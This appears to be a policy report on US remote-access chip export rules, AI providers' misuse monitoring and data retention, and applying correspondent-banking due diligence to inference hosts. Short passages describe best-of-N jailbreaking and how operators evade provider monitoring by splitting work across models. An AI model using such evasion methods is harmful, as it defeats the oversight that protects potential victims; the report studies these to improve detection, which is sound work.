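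The 2014 opinion weighs against this case because it held that using software on someone else's server was not an export. Wiley Rein judges that the new rule considerably narrows the bureau's old position but does not entirely overturn it. Congress has also treated access to rented machines separately from access to finished software, and the Senate's bill leaves software out. A host could argue that it sells a service that happens to need chips, much as an online translator does, and that nobody would say the translator's users are renting computing power.

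Earlier in 2026, Commerce blurred the line between using a model and receiving one when it informed Anthropic by letter that sending the company's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals required a licence. The letter covered transmitting the models, and IAPS find it unclear whether that included use over the internet, but Anthropic switched off access for users anyway. IAPS doubt that existing law clearly supports such a broad reading, which is one reason they want Congress to define the bureau's power over software.

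If token sales do count, somebody still has to measure them. A host normally spreads requests over a shared pool of machines, so a Chinese customer's text might pass through any of 2,000 chips, occupying each for a fraction of a second. The customer could be said to have access to all 2,000 chips, which is far above the threshold, or to use the equivalent of two, which is far below it. A host could avoid the problem by capping each customer's traffic and calculating how many chips the cap represents, but it would be guessing that officials accept the method.

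The hypothetical Singapore company already needs a licence for new chips in Malaysia. Under the rule, it must now also consider who uses its existing chips through its only customer, the reseller, because indirect access counts. If the service is small, the threshold exempts it whoever the users are. If the service is large and the reseller won't disclose its customers, the company risks being treated as having the knowledge that triggers the licence requirement, because it chose to go ahead without finding out who they were.

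### How hosts and lenders have reacted

Without waiting for guidance on tokens, Bitdeer has blocked network addresses in D:5 countries from both its chip rentals and its token service, and has tightened identity checks for all customers, according to EconoTimes' *Bitdeer AI Cloud Restricts Access Under U.S. Export Rules* (2026). The company says it imposed the limits to comply with American export rules. This does not settle whether the rules cover token sales, but it suggests that at least one host considers it safer to assume they do.

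The address block checks where a user connects from, while the rule depends on a customer's size and parentage. The block therefore stops a student in Beijing who wants to ask a few questions, although the student is not a company and would never reach the threshold. It lets through the Singapore office of a Hangzhou company, which the rule is meant to cover. Only the identity checks can catch that office. The block is still easy to run, and it gives the host something to show an investigator.

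Lenders have also begun to write export controls into contracts. Citi and JPMorgan added terms on American chip exports to a loan for Bridge Data Centres, according to *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026), which cites Bloomberg. Bridge belongs to the investment firm Bain and once supplied Megaspeed, a Singapore company that *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes as suspected of selling Chinese firms remote access to American chips. A data centre that ignores the controls could therefore face action from its bank before the US government acts. Banks are well placed to enforce the controls because data-centre owners need to borrow again for every new hall.

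### Arguments for the rule and against it

Supporters say the rule is overdue because a Chinese company that may not buy a chip should not be able to rent the same chip by the hour. In its statement of purpose, BIS says the rule aims to bring remote access into line with physical shipment. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, called the rule an important step that would help to protect America's lead in AI (*Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). The rule also needs fewer officials than universal identity checks would, because it concentrates on large clusters and puts the burden on firms that want more chips.

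One objection is that the bureau may lack the power to tie chip exports to a data centre's customers. While promoting the Remote Access Security Act, Senator McCormick argued that existing law did not let the bureau require a licence when someone used advanced chips remotely to train a model. Latham & Watkins quote him to explain why the sponsors thought a new law was necessary. The bureau answers that it is licensing chips, which it has always been able to do, and that the licence depends on how the buyer will use them. This argument works well for new shipments. It is weaker when a data centre received its chips lawfully and later accepts a Chinese customer, because no chip has moved. The bureau then has to treat the new customer as a transfer, and a court may eventually have to decide whether it is one.

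The control also appears to leave out chips that stay in the United States. A chip in Virginia has not been exported, so a Chinese company that rents it seems to fall outside § 744.24. The Remote Access Security Act would cover that case, which gives supporters a reason to keep pressing for it.

Lawyers particularly question how the bureau treats past conduct. Morrison Foerster write that the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely. Hosts could rely on the 2009 and 2014 opinions, and as late as July 2026 Freshfields was telling clients that export controls did not generally prohibit selling such services. The bureau's May 2026 guidance concerned a different problem, chips that may have needed a licence because of who bought them, and according to Hogan Lovells it did not require data centres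 to stop using even those chips, pending further notice. If the bureau now means that remote service was already unlawful in some cases, hosts that followed the published position could face penalties. If it means only that they need a licence from now on, the 90-day deadline is a fairly ordinary transition.

The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the bureau to issue it. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a bureau rule that the bureau had not written. This doesn't make the rule wrong, but hosts will have many technical questions about pooled chips and linked sites, and the agency answering them did not draft the text.

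Egan and Heim fear that a ban would drive Chinese customers to other suppliers. That concern applies less strongly to this rule, since large customers may apply for licences and small ones need none. The rule comes closer to a ban if the bureau grants few licences.

### Who the customer is, and hardly what it does

Most of the dangers that the bureau lists are uses of a model: designing weapons, spying through computer networks, disrupting systems and spreading disinformation. The rule, however, depends on where the customer has its headquarters. A host needs a licence to rent 800 H100s to a Chinese company for predicting crop yields, but renting 8,000 to a company from a country outside D:5 for developing tools to attack power grids does not trigger § 744.24.

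Testing where a customer is headquartered makes sense for supporters who mainly want to slow a rival's AI industry. They want to deny computing capacity to all Chinese developers, even those whose current projects are harmless, because the Chinese state might call on any of them. The test protects much less well against misuse. The attacker in the hospital example needs only a few machines and may live anywhere. The sanctioned company with its invoices would also go unnoticed, even if it were Chinese, because its requests would use only a small part of one chip.

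A customer's use of the computing power matters at only two points. A host has to know whether a large Chinese customer is running a recommender system, and the bureau can consider the purpose when it decides on a licence. Even there, the host is more likely to rely on the customer's description than on its traffic. The due-diligence duty, as the bureau summarises it, does not require a host to look at prompts or answers, so a host could comply fully without monitoring for abuse.

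## The case for leaving detection to whoever runs the model

Misuse of a model mostly shows up in prompts and answers, which the November rule does not require anyone to read. In the hospital example, the attacker runs an open-weight model on a few rented machines, and neither the building's owner nor the chip provider sees the prompts. If the attacker sent the same prompts to a hosted model, the host could read them and refuse the request or close that account without affecting anyone else.

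The firm that runs a model can see how requests fit together over days or weeks, and it can link them to an account, a payment method and a network address. A reseller may have the same information, but it cannot change how the model responds.

The text doesn't always show whether a request is misuse, though. A security company testing a hospital's systems with permission may type exactly what an attacker would. Providers have therefore started to combine monitoring with identity checks for their most dangerous capabilities.

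### From a request to a ban

The first check happens while the model is answering. On its Azure cloud, Microsoft evaluates prompts and answers and filters harmful content according to set thresholds. It does this mostly with classifiers, which are programs that sort text or images into categories. AWS also scans images automatically and may block a request that appears to involve child sexual abuse material.

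Checking one request at a time misses some attacks. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one will get past the model's safeguards. Each version may look like an odd, isolated question. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also be hard to recognise until a classifier compares many requests, which is only possible if the provider has kept them.

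Patterns of use can also reveal a stolen account. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports misuse by people who had taken business customers' login details. An identity check would not catch this because the customer is genuine, so a sudden change in behaviour may be the only sign.

When a classifier flags something, a person may read it. Anthropic says that none of its staff can read retained business conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can gain access, for example after a flag, and the system logs each access in a form they cannot alter. Flagged text may then stay on file for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*

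Providers sometimes contact a customer before closing its account. Microsoft typically gives customers a chance to explain or fix the problem unless the abuse is severe or recurring. AWS may suspend a customer who ignores its emails about a suspected violation. Contacting the customer makes sense when the offender is one user of a large customer's app, but if the customer is the offender, it warns them that the provider has noticed.

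After banning a user, a provider may share what it has learned. Anthropic says in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that it shares intelligence with authorities and other companies where it considers this appropriate. Sharing matters because a person banned by one company may well try another, but each provider decides what to share and with whom.

### Thirty days, with exceptions

Most of the large providers keep text for about 30 days. OpenAI stores prompts, responses and classifier results from its API, the interface through which businesses use its models, for up to 30 days by default. It may keep them longer to comply with the law or to protect its services or other people. Microsoft also keeps text from OpenAI's models on Azure for up to 30 days and does not let OpenAI see it, according to a Microsoft employee's forum answer (Singh 2025, *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy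 2025*).

Google's position is clearest for the Claude models it sells on Anthropic's behalf. Since June 2026, Anthropic has required that text from its strongest models be retained for at least 30 days on every platform, and on Google Cloud that text stays in Google's cloud. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six of these models, the newest added in November.

| Service | How long the text is kept | Who may avoid storage | Who may read it |
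|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own API | Up to 30 days by default | Customers whom OpenAI approves | OpenAI staff, unless the customer has a private arrangement |
| Anthropic's own API | Usually up to 30 days, but up to 2 years if flagged | Customers with an agreement; for the strongest models, only selected customers for a limited time | A few approved Anthropic reviewers |
| OpenAI models on Microsoft Azure | Up to 30 days | Customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme, if approved | Microsoft staff, but not OpenAI |
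| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 on AWS | Up to 30 days | Selected customers until 31 December 2026 | AWS staff, after a flag |
| Strongest Claude models on Google Cloud | At least 30 days | Selected customers for a limited time | Text stays in Google's cloud |

The exceptions mostly go to established businesses. Microsoft accepts applications for modified monitoring only from customers and partners that its account teams manage or that belong to an eligible programme, and it may apply stricter criteria to some advanced models. Someone who opens a new account with a stolen card is therefore unlikely to qualify.

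But an approved customer may have thousands of users the provider does not know. OpenAI makes customers with reduced logging responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies and for any reporting the law requires. This shifts detection from a company with specialised classifiers to one that may have none. If the reseller in the Singapore example were approved for reduced logging, its users would become harder to monitor, and the reseller would be responsible for monitoring them.

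OpenAI can withdraw a customer's exemption for particular models, after written notice, if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It can then store and read the traffic that its classifiers flag.

### Monitoring without a copy

Banks, hospitals and law firms have pressed providers not to keep their text. OpenAI and Anthropic have responded with systems that look for patterns across requests while the customer keeps control of the data. OpenAI previewed its version, Private Safety Processing, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The text is stored either on the customer's own infrastructure or on OpenAI's, encrypted with the customer's keys. Automated systems analyse it and send OpenAI a limited signal about the type of activity. The customer receives the full alert and can share the text if it wants to appeal.

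Anthropic designed its equivalent, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with more than 100 customers, including the largest American banks, and it was due to reach customers in phases from autumn 2026. Automated systems examine a rolling window of stored traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for stolen credentials. The flags go directly to the customer, whose own staff investigate, and the system does not require anyone at Anthropic to review them.

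Alerting the customer helps when the customer is a victim of the misuse. A bank will want to know that a thief is using an employee's login, and its security team can probably investigate better than Anthropic could. But a front company that opened an account to write malware would learn from an alert only that someone had noticed. OpenAI's design handles this case better because OpenAI gets enough information to act against the account, even though it cannot read the text. Anthropic partly reduces the risk by limiting its scheme to eligible customers.

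Customers who want their data stored in a particular country also get less logging. To store text outside the United States, an OpenAI customer must get approval for one of the company's reduced-monitoring arrangements and sign a contract amendment. In Singapore, OpenAI offers only local storage. In the United Arab Emirates, it also runs some models locally, after a further approval. It may still process account details, billing information and usage statistics outside the chosen country. When a customer uses a Gulf data centre, OpenAI may therefore know a good deal about who the customer is and how much it uses the models, but keep less of what its users write than it would by default in the United States.

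### Identity checks for stronger capabilities

Because an authorised tester and an attacker may send the same request, OpenAI lets verified security workers do more than other users. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, and by April it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). People in the highest tiers can use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model version that refuses fewer security requests and can look for weaknesses in compiled software without its source code.

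OpenAI may restrict these more permissive models when it cannot see how someone uses them, especially under zero data retention or on another company's platform. So it gives verified customers more freedom, but still wants to see how they use it.

Access to the strongest models is narrower still. Fortune (2026) reported in September that only a small group of testers, including the US government, would get the full cybersecurity abilities of GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic limits its Mythos models to approved partners. Its generally available Fable models use the same underlying models with more safeguards, particularly for cyber and biological work.

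Checks for ordinary access are lighter, and many customers may never face one. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a business may have to give its legal name, address, registration or tax number, and official documents, which OpenAI may compare with public records. A person may have to show a physical government identity document and take a selfie, and can verify only one account or organisation. Someone who fails keeps the access they already had.

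Anthropic asks for much the same documents but only for "a few use cases", according to *Identity verification on Claude*. An outside firm, Persona, collects and holds the images. Neither company lists beneficial owners in its requirements, though the 2024 American proposal would have required cloud providers to identify them.

That omission matters for Anthropic's own rules. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), the company barred organisations subject to control from countries where it does not offer its products, such as China, wherever those organisations operate. The ban includes any organisation more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those countries. Anthropic's two main reasons were that governments could compel such firms to share data or help intelligence services, and that the firms could use Claude to improve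 their own models by distillation (training one model on another's answers).

Like the November rule, Anthropic's restriction does not depend only on where a customer is incorporated, but it has no minimum volume. The Dutch subsidiary of a Chinese retailer could rent a few chips without an American licence but could not buy any access to Claude. To enforce this, Anthropic needs to know who owns its customers. A passport and a company registration number do not show ownership by themselves, though the number may help Anthropic find the owners in a register.

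OpenAI publishes a list of supported countries and territories and may block accounts that use or resell its API elsewhere.

### What providers have caught

The companies' threat reports show that monitoring finds real misuse. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Its September 2026 report covered disrupted operations in seven areas, including surveillance, fraud, biological misuse and conventional weapons. According to CyberScoop, these included a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates producing exploits, which are code that takes advantage of software flaws.

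Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) summarises a case OpenAI published in October 2026. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, but a group there reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. The group targeted countries across Latin America. Much of its work aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation, and some aimed to influence politics, especially in Argentina and Bolivia.

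The group appears to have controlled a supposed research organisation, the Social Research Center, through an invented person called Mia Clark. The evidence suggests that the organisation's employees in Latin America did not know they were working for Russians. The operators also claimed that in May 2026 they used a fake email address that appeared to belong to an education authority. OpenAI named the operation "Dark Clark" and rated it Category 5, the highest level of any operation it has disrupted. It banned the accounts and gave information to the relevant authorities.

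In most cases OpenAI did not see the operators use its models to write propaganda. They mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior about what they had done. A filter for propaganda alone could have missed them, and the location block had already failed. OpenAI could describe the operation in detail because it could read those reports. The operators may have exaggerated their success to impress the superior, so their claims about getting false stories into the news need separate evidence.

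In the same report, OpenAI described an Iranian operation that placed almost 100 articles under invented bylines. Two months earlier, OpenAI had banned Russian accounts promoting a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. Its investigation began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a website full of copied academic work, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). The campaign apparently reached few people.

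None of these reports shows how much misuse the companies missed. The 832 accounts are only those the company detected, with no estimate of how many similar accounts went unnoticed. Banks can compare the card fraud their systems catch with the losses customers report afterwards. An AI provider can't make this comparison, because the victim of a ransomware attack rarely knows which model, if any, helped to write the code. Outside testers could get a better estimate by planting known misuse on a service and measuring how much of it the provider finds.

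Cases like Dark Clark may also overrepresent careless offenders. Dark Clark's operators wrote down their plans in a service whose provider looks for such operations. A more cautious group could plan on a private model and send only harmless-looking translations to ChatGPT. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that offenders may use different companies' models at different stages, so one provider sees only part of an operation.

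### Almost all of it is voluntary

OpenAI says the law requires it and other frontier model providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material. It scans images that customers submit and keeps suspected material for manual review, even for customers with zero data retention. AWS may report such images to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearing house. The legal duty OpenAI describes is to report what it has found, and neither company cites a law requiring it to search for such material.

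The other measures, including the 30-day logs and the bans, come from the providers' own policies and contracts. Neither the 2024 proposal nor the November rule sets a minimum standard for detecting misuse.

Companies can introduce and revise voluntary monitoring faster than a legislature could act. Anthropic introduced its 30-day rule the day it released Fable 5 and revised the arrangement within months when customers objected. But the same freedom lets a company relax its monitoring whenever a large customer or a competitor's offer gives it a reason to. In its August announcement, OpenAI pointed out that some recent frontier models came with compulsory retention, and presented its own system as a way to keep offering zero retention. Commercial pressure here pushes companies to store less data. It may also produce better technology, as both companies' new systems suggest, provided that customers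 keep demanding safety as well as privacy.

### When the host did not make the model

So far, the firms monitoring for misuse have mostly been developers with their own threat-intelligence teams, or large cloud providers under contract to those developers. When a host serves an open-weight model, only the host's own policy applies.

AWS's retention rule for OpenAI's models exempts four open-weight ones, including two versions of gpt-oss-safeguard, which developers use to classify harmful content. AWS may still use automatic detection on all four and suspend customers who break its terms. Weaker models may justify lighter treatment, but the exemption removes the stored record needed to spot an attack spread over many requests.

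On Azure, who runs the model depends on how the customer deploys it. Under what Microsoft calls managed compute, Azure puts a catalogue model on virtual machines dedicated to one customer, who manages the infrastructure. The customer may then be the only party able in practice to monitor how people use the model. Zhou and colleagues note that private deployments, in which the customer controls or audits the environment, are common in finance, healthcare and government. Organisations in these sectors usually have compliance staff, but a small company renting the same machines may not.

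Anthropic and Microsoft divide the work differently for Claude on Azure. According to an answer on the Microsoft Learn forum, Anthropic runs the model on infrastructure it manages and processes the prompts, while Microsoft handles identity and billing. Neither firm holds the whole record, so investigating a suspicious account may require cooperation from both.

Smaller hosts vary more. For example, OpenRouter has three tiers, and Tinfoil uses sealed hardware. Bitdeer cannot learn what its customers ask from its new address blocks and identity checks.

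| Where the open-weight model runs | What the operator keeps or sees | Who could notice misuse across many requests |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, for OpenAI's gpt-oss models | Automatic detection, but no retention for abuse detection | Probably nobody, unless the customer keeps logs |
| Azure managed compute | The customer manages the machines | The customer |
| Hosts listed on OpenRouter | From no routine storage to storage for a stated period | Hosts that store requests, if they look |
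| Tinfoil, behind DuckDuckGo | Sealed text that Tinfoil cannot read | Neither Tinfoil nor anyone else who sees only sealed text |

Leaving detection to the host therefore works best for closed models, whose developers have strong reasons to protect them. Anthropic extended its safety policy to AWS, Google and Microsoft by making retention a condition of selling Fable through their platforms. Developers of open-weight models usually cannot enforce such a condition.

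### Who would monitor Kimi K3?

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters that the company says rivals the best American models on some tasks. By late August Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google to sell K3 through their clouds, according to a Reuters report summarised by China Money Network (2026). Moonshot wanted up to 30 percent of the revenue from K3 services. The talks were at an early stage and might not lead to an agreement.

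American officials were already hostile to Moonshot. On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to develop K3, and said it had gained access to restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand. Moonshot denied that K3's performance came from distillation. In September, Anthropic's threat report named Moonshot among the Chinese laboratories it accuses of copying Claude, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

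If the three clouds hosted K3, they would have to monitor it themselves. Moonshot could not realistically do so, because American customers and officials would hardly accept a Chinese company receiving their prompts. AWS stores text for abuse detection only for the OpenAI and Anthropic models it names, so it would have to add K3 to that list or rely on checks without storage. Anthropic pushed AWS towards retaining text for Fable, but for K3 the pressure would have to come from the clouds themselves or the government.

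K3's size limits the alternatives to the big clouds but does not eliminate them. Stored at eight bits per parameter, its weights take up 2.8 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips, and a working service needs somewhat more. Most people and many companies cannot afford that, which is why analysts expect the big clouds to become K3's main route to international business customers. But the hardware needed is less than a tenth of the computing power at which the November rule requires a licence for serving Chinese companies, and many independent hosts own far more.

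Customers could therefore still get K3 if the deal were refused, but some would use smaller hosts, which may keep logs for up to 30 days or not at all. Accepting the deal would put more of K3's users on platforms that have abuse teams and can suspend accounts. If the large clouds choose to look for misuse, they are probably the better place for K3 on that count, though not on the dispute over copying or the money that Moonshot would earn.

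## The case for copying the rules of correspondent banking

The developer of an open-weight model usually cannot make a small host keep logs, and the host may know nothing about the people behind a reseller's account. Banks have a similar problem. A bank in New York may process payments for thousands of people in Tallinn who are not its customers, because their own bank holds an account with it. Regulators expect the New York bank to know the foreign bank well, watch its payments and end the relationship if the foreign bank proves careless or dishonest, but they do not expect it to identify all these people.

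Egan and Heim took know-your-customer checks from banking, and the 2024 proposal for American cloud providers treated foreign resellers much as banking law treats foreign banks. Copying the banking rules more fully would make suppliers of chips, computing power or models responsible for choosing and supervising the hosts that depend on them, and the hosts would still identify their own users.

### How a payment crosses a border

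Suppose a furniture maker in Estonia owes $20,000 to a timber merchant in Oregon. The furniture maker's Estonian bank, called the respondent, keeps a dollar account at an American bank, called the correspondent. When the furniture maker orders the payment, the respondent takes the money from the firm's account and sends the correspondent a payment message. The correspondent then deducts $20,000 from the respondent's dollar account and passes it on to the merchant's bank.

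The correspondent sees the amount, the date and the names in the message. The Estonian bank has the furniture maker's registration papers and a record of who owns the firm and what it normally buys, but the correspondent does not. So the correspondent can notice an odd payment but usually cannot explain it without asking.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is the intergovernmental body that sets international standards against money laundering. According to its *Guidance on Correspondent Banking Services* (2016), large international banks typically act as correspondents for thousands of other banks. A small bank without an American account may also send its customers' payments through a larger bank that has one, which FATF calls a nested relationship.

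### What a correspondent must find out

CFATF's *FATF Recommendation 13*, a copy published by FATF's Caribbean counterpart, sets out the basic duties. Before opening an account for a foreign bank, the correspondent must:

- learn what business the respondent does, what reputation it has and how well its home authorities supervise it
- assess its controls against money laundering
- get approval from its own senior management
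- establish which bank is responsible for what.

Recommendation 13 also forbids accounts for shell banks and requires correspondent banks to satisfy themselves that their respondents do not let shell banks use their accounts. FATF defines a shell bank as one with no physical presence in the country that licensed it and no connection to a properly supervised financial group. A local agent or a few junior staff do not count as a physical presence, because the people who run the bank must be in the country.

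In its guidance, FATF says a correspondent bank should identify the respondent bank's beneficial owners, ask what types of customers will use the account, and estimate how much money will pass through it. The correspondent should also check that someone independent audits the respondent's controls. For a riskier respondent, it might interview the compliance officers or visit the bank.

The correspondent does not have to check the respondent's customers. FATF repeated this several times in 2016 because banks had come to believe they had a duty to "know your customer's customer". When its monitoring flags a payment, the correspondent asks the respondent about it, normally after the payment has gone through. It may ask how long the customer has been with the respondent, who owns the customer's company, where the money came from and what the payment was for. If the respondent does not answer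 promptly, the correspondent may report the payment as suspicious and reconsider the whole relationship.

Stricter rules apply to "payable-through" accounts, which the respondent's customers use directly, for example by writing cheques on them. The correspondent must be able to identify the person using the account. It must also be satisfied that the respondent has checked these customers and can hand over their details on request.

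American law adds a duty to report. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that enforces the main American law against money laundering, summarises the rules in its *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026). An American bank must have a due-diligence programme for foreign banks' accounts, weigh the quality of supervision in the foreign bank's home country, and periodically compare the account's activity with what the foreign bank said to expect. It must also report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more, generally within 30 days of detecting them. A transaction can be suspicious simply because it has no apparent lawful purpose or is out of character for the customer.

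That order concerned Bank of America, the second-largest American bank. According to *Treasury Hits Bank of America With $1.21 Billion in AML and Sanctions* (2026), the bank admitted that it failed to conduct due diligence on foreign banks' correspondent accounts and to report more than $5 billion in suspicious transactions on time. FinCEN's order covers conduct from January 2018 to July 2025. A system that relies on large firms to police smaller ones abroad therefore needs a regulator to check the large firms, and even then a failure can last for years.

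### Danske Bank's answers to its American banks

Danske Bank, the largest bank in Denmark, bought a Finnish bank with a big Estonian business in 2007. The Estonian business specialised in customers who lived outside Estonia, many of them in Russia. They wanted dollars, which it provided through accounts at several American banks. About $160 billion passed through these accounts for non-resident customers between 2007 and 2016, according to the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which Danske accepted as true.

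The American banks asked the sort of questions that Recommendation 13 requires. One, which the Department calls U.S. Bank 1, visited Tallinn in September 2008. Branch staff told it falsely that every customer had to attend a meeting in Estonia. They also admitted that when U.S. Bank 1 queried a client, they advised the client to split its business between two or three companies so that U.S. Bank 1's monitoring would not flag it. U.S. Bank 1 asked them to stop. Danske's head office replied that there had been a misunderstanding and promised that automated monitoring would reach Tallinn by the end of 2009. It never did; Danske's executives had cancelled the plan to move the Baltic branches onto the bank's central computer system because it would cost too much.

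In December 2011 U.S. Bank 1 asked the branch about a shell company that seemed to be dealing with sanctioned entities, including whether the branch knew of any affiliates. The branch's relationship manager answered no, although the company's owner had accounts there for three other companies. When U.S. Bank 1 told the branch to stop sending the company's payments, the manager replied that the company no longer had an account. This was true, but the owner kept banking through the other three companies.

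U.S. Bank 1 eventually concluded that the non-resident business was too opaque, and in August 2013 it and Danske agreed to close the account within 90 days. Danske had already approached another American bank, U.S. Bank 3. Danske told U.S. Bank 3 that it wanted to concentrate its payments with fewer providers, and did not mention U.S. Bank 1's concerns.

U.S. Bank 3 sent questionnaires. The branch's head of anti-money-laundering answered that it had no high-risk customers, although a year earlier he had helped write a memo about how many it had. A compliance executive in Copenhagen was prepared to vouch for the branch even though he knew it did not screen incoming payments against sanctions lists, because he reasoned that U.S. Bank 3's own screening would catch any prohibited payments. The account opened in October 2013.

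Two months later a senior employee in Estonia reported the suspicious accounts to Danske's management, and the bank's own auditors confirmed the problem within days. Danske told neither the authorities nor the American banks. U.S. Bank 3 cancelled a planned inspection in Estonia after a reassuring meeting in July 2014. In May 2015 it asked Danske to stop sending it payments for shell companies. Danske instead sent more of these payments, because another American bank had stopped accepting them.

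Danske pleaded guilty in December 2022 to conspiracy to commit bank fraud and agreed to forfeit $2.059 billion, with credit for about $850 million paid to other authorities (Department of Justice, *Danske Bank Pleads Guilty to Fraud on U.S. Banks*). A judge approved the agreement the following month (Bloomberg Law, *Danske Bank Forfeits $2 Billion After Pleading Guilty to Fraud*, 2023).

The Danske case is evidence against relying on questionnaires to keep careless firms out. Danske answered every one, and U.S. Bank 3 believed the answers. U.S. Bank 1 got its useful warnings from the payments it could see and from its visit. Even so, it took nearly five years after that visit to end the relationship, and nothing it had learned reached U.S. Bank 3.

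The questionnaires did matter in court, because Danske was charged with deceiving the American banks and its false answers were much of the evidence. A supplier's questions to a host could have the same effect, because a host that lies to keep its supply may be committing fraud even if its home country has no rule about checking customers. Withholding information can be punishable too. Morrison Foerster's newsletter *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Swedish bank Swedbank agreed to pay New York's financial regulator $50 million for withholding information about its dealings with a law firm at the centre of the Panama Papers leak. The penalty did not concern money laundering itself.

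### Cutting off a foreign institution

Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act lets the US Treasury act against a foreign institution that is too dangerous to leave to each bank's judgment. FinCEN, to which the Treasury Secretary has delegated this power, must first find reasonable grounds to conclude that the institution is "of primary money laundering concern". The finding can also cover a whole country, a class of transactions or a type of account. FinCEN can then impose up to five "special measures" on American banks. Four of them require extra records and reports. The fifth prohibits correspondent accounts for the institution or sets conditions on them.

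FinCEN's *Imposition of Special Measure Regarding Huione Group as a Foreign Financial Institution* (2025) applied the fifth measure to a conglomerate based in Cambodia. FinCEN found that Huione Group had laundered the proceeds of online investment scams and money stolen by North Korea's Lazarus Group, a sanctioned hacking organisation. One of Huione's businesses was an online marketplace where merchants sold money-laundering services and equipment for running scams. The marketplace stated that it "does not participate in nor understand the specific business of the customer". Chainalysis, a cryptocurrency-tracing company, found that the marketplace had processed at least $49 billion in cryptocurrency since 2021.

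FinCEN proposed in May 2025 to ban American banks from holding accounts for Huione, and the ban took effect on 17 November. The banks must also apply special due diligence to their other foreign accounts, to stop Huione from routing its dollars through a bank in a third country. Because the order binds American banks, FinCEN did not need Cambodia's help.

Cambodia had already revoked the licence of Huione's payments company, according to media reports in March 2025. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* for the first quarter of 2026 reports that the Swiss regulator revoked the licence of MBaer Merchant Bank and ordered its liquidation on 6 February, and that FinCEN proposed a section 311 measure about three weeks later. The proposal was not yet final when the newsletter appeared. The US can use section 311 without the home state, but in both cases the home state acted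 first.

The 2024 proposal for American clouds included its own special measures, but it did not set out how to judge a foreign host that does not resell American infrastructure in as much detail as Recommendation 13 does for foreign banks.

### Putting AI firms in the banks' places

In an AI version of these rules, the correspondent would be a firm that a host depends on, such as a chip supplier, a cloud provider or a model developer. The host would be the respondent, and a reseller would be a nested bank.

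| Role in banking | Counterpart in AI | What carries over | What does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondent bank | Chip supplier, cloud provider or model developer | It can refuse to supply a careless host | A chip supplier sees no traffic at all |
| Respondent bank | Inference host | It serves people its supplier never meets | It usually has no licence or supervisor like a bank's |
| Nested bank | Reseller | It adds a layer between the supplier and the user | It may be a very small business with no compliance staff |
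| Respondent's customer | End user | The nearest firm is best placed to identify them | That firm may never have asked for identification |
| Payment message | Prompt | The firm in the middle handles it | It has no standard field for the sender or the purpose |

Suppose the hypothetical Singapore company owns its servers in Malaysia. Before delivering more chips, the supplier would ask who owns the company, what customers it serves and whether any of them resell. The November rule already requires chip exporters to look into their customers' ties to listed countries. Bank-style rules would add questions about whether the company monitors for misuse, who audits it and how it chose the reseller. The supplier would learn that the reseller exists but would not have to identify the reseller's users.

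After delivery, the chip supplier would know almost nothing about how the company used its chips. Unlike a correspondent bank, which handles every payment and can query a strange one the next day, the supplier handles none of the prompts. It could only repeat its questions from time to time and withhold the next order if it disliked the answers. If the company rented its machines from a cloud provider, the provider could at least compare the hours used with the business the company had described, much as a bank compares payments with a customer's stated purpose.

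The rules fit better between the company and the reseller, whose relationship closely resembles that of a correspondent bank and its respondent. Suppose the company notices that one of the reseller's customers has spent a week asking for help with ransomware. It could send the reseller a request for information, asking how long the customer's account has existed, who pays for it and what the customer claims to do. Together, the two firms would then have both the text of the requests and the customer's identity, and the company would not need to collect passports from all of the reseller's customers.

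The sanctioned firm that translates its invoices is a harder case because only the reseller can catch it. The company could examine how the reseller screens customers and test a sample of them. If the reseller lied, the company would be in U.S. Bank 3's position, except that it could only guess from the invoices that something was wrong.

The rule for payable-through accounts also has a counterpart for AI resellers. A reseller may give its users credentials to send requests straight to the company's servers, or it may forward all their requests under its own account. If the company copied the banks exactly, it would require identity checks only for users with direct access. But forwarded traffic is harder to monitor, and a reseller with something to hide would choose forwarding. An AI rule would do better to require identification in both cases.

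FATF suggests that a bank may ask a money-transfer firm to keep one account for its own business and another for its customers' payments, with further accounts for riskier customers. A host could ask the same of a reseller with very little effort. The host could then spot sudden changes more easily and suspend the riskiest traffic without cutting off everyone else.

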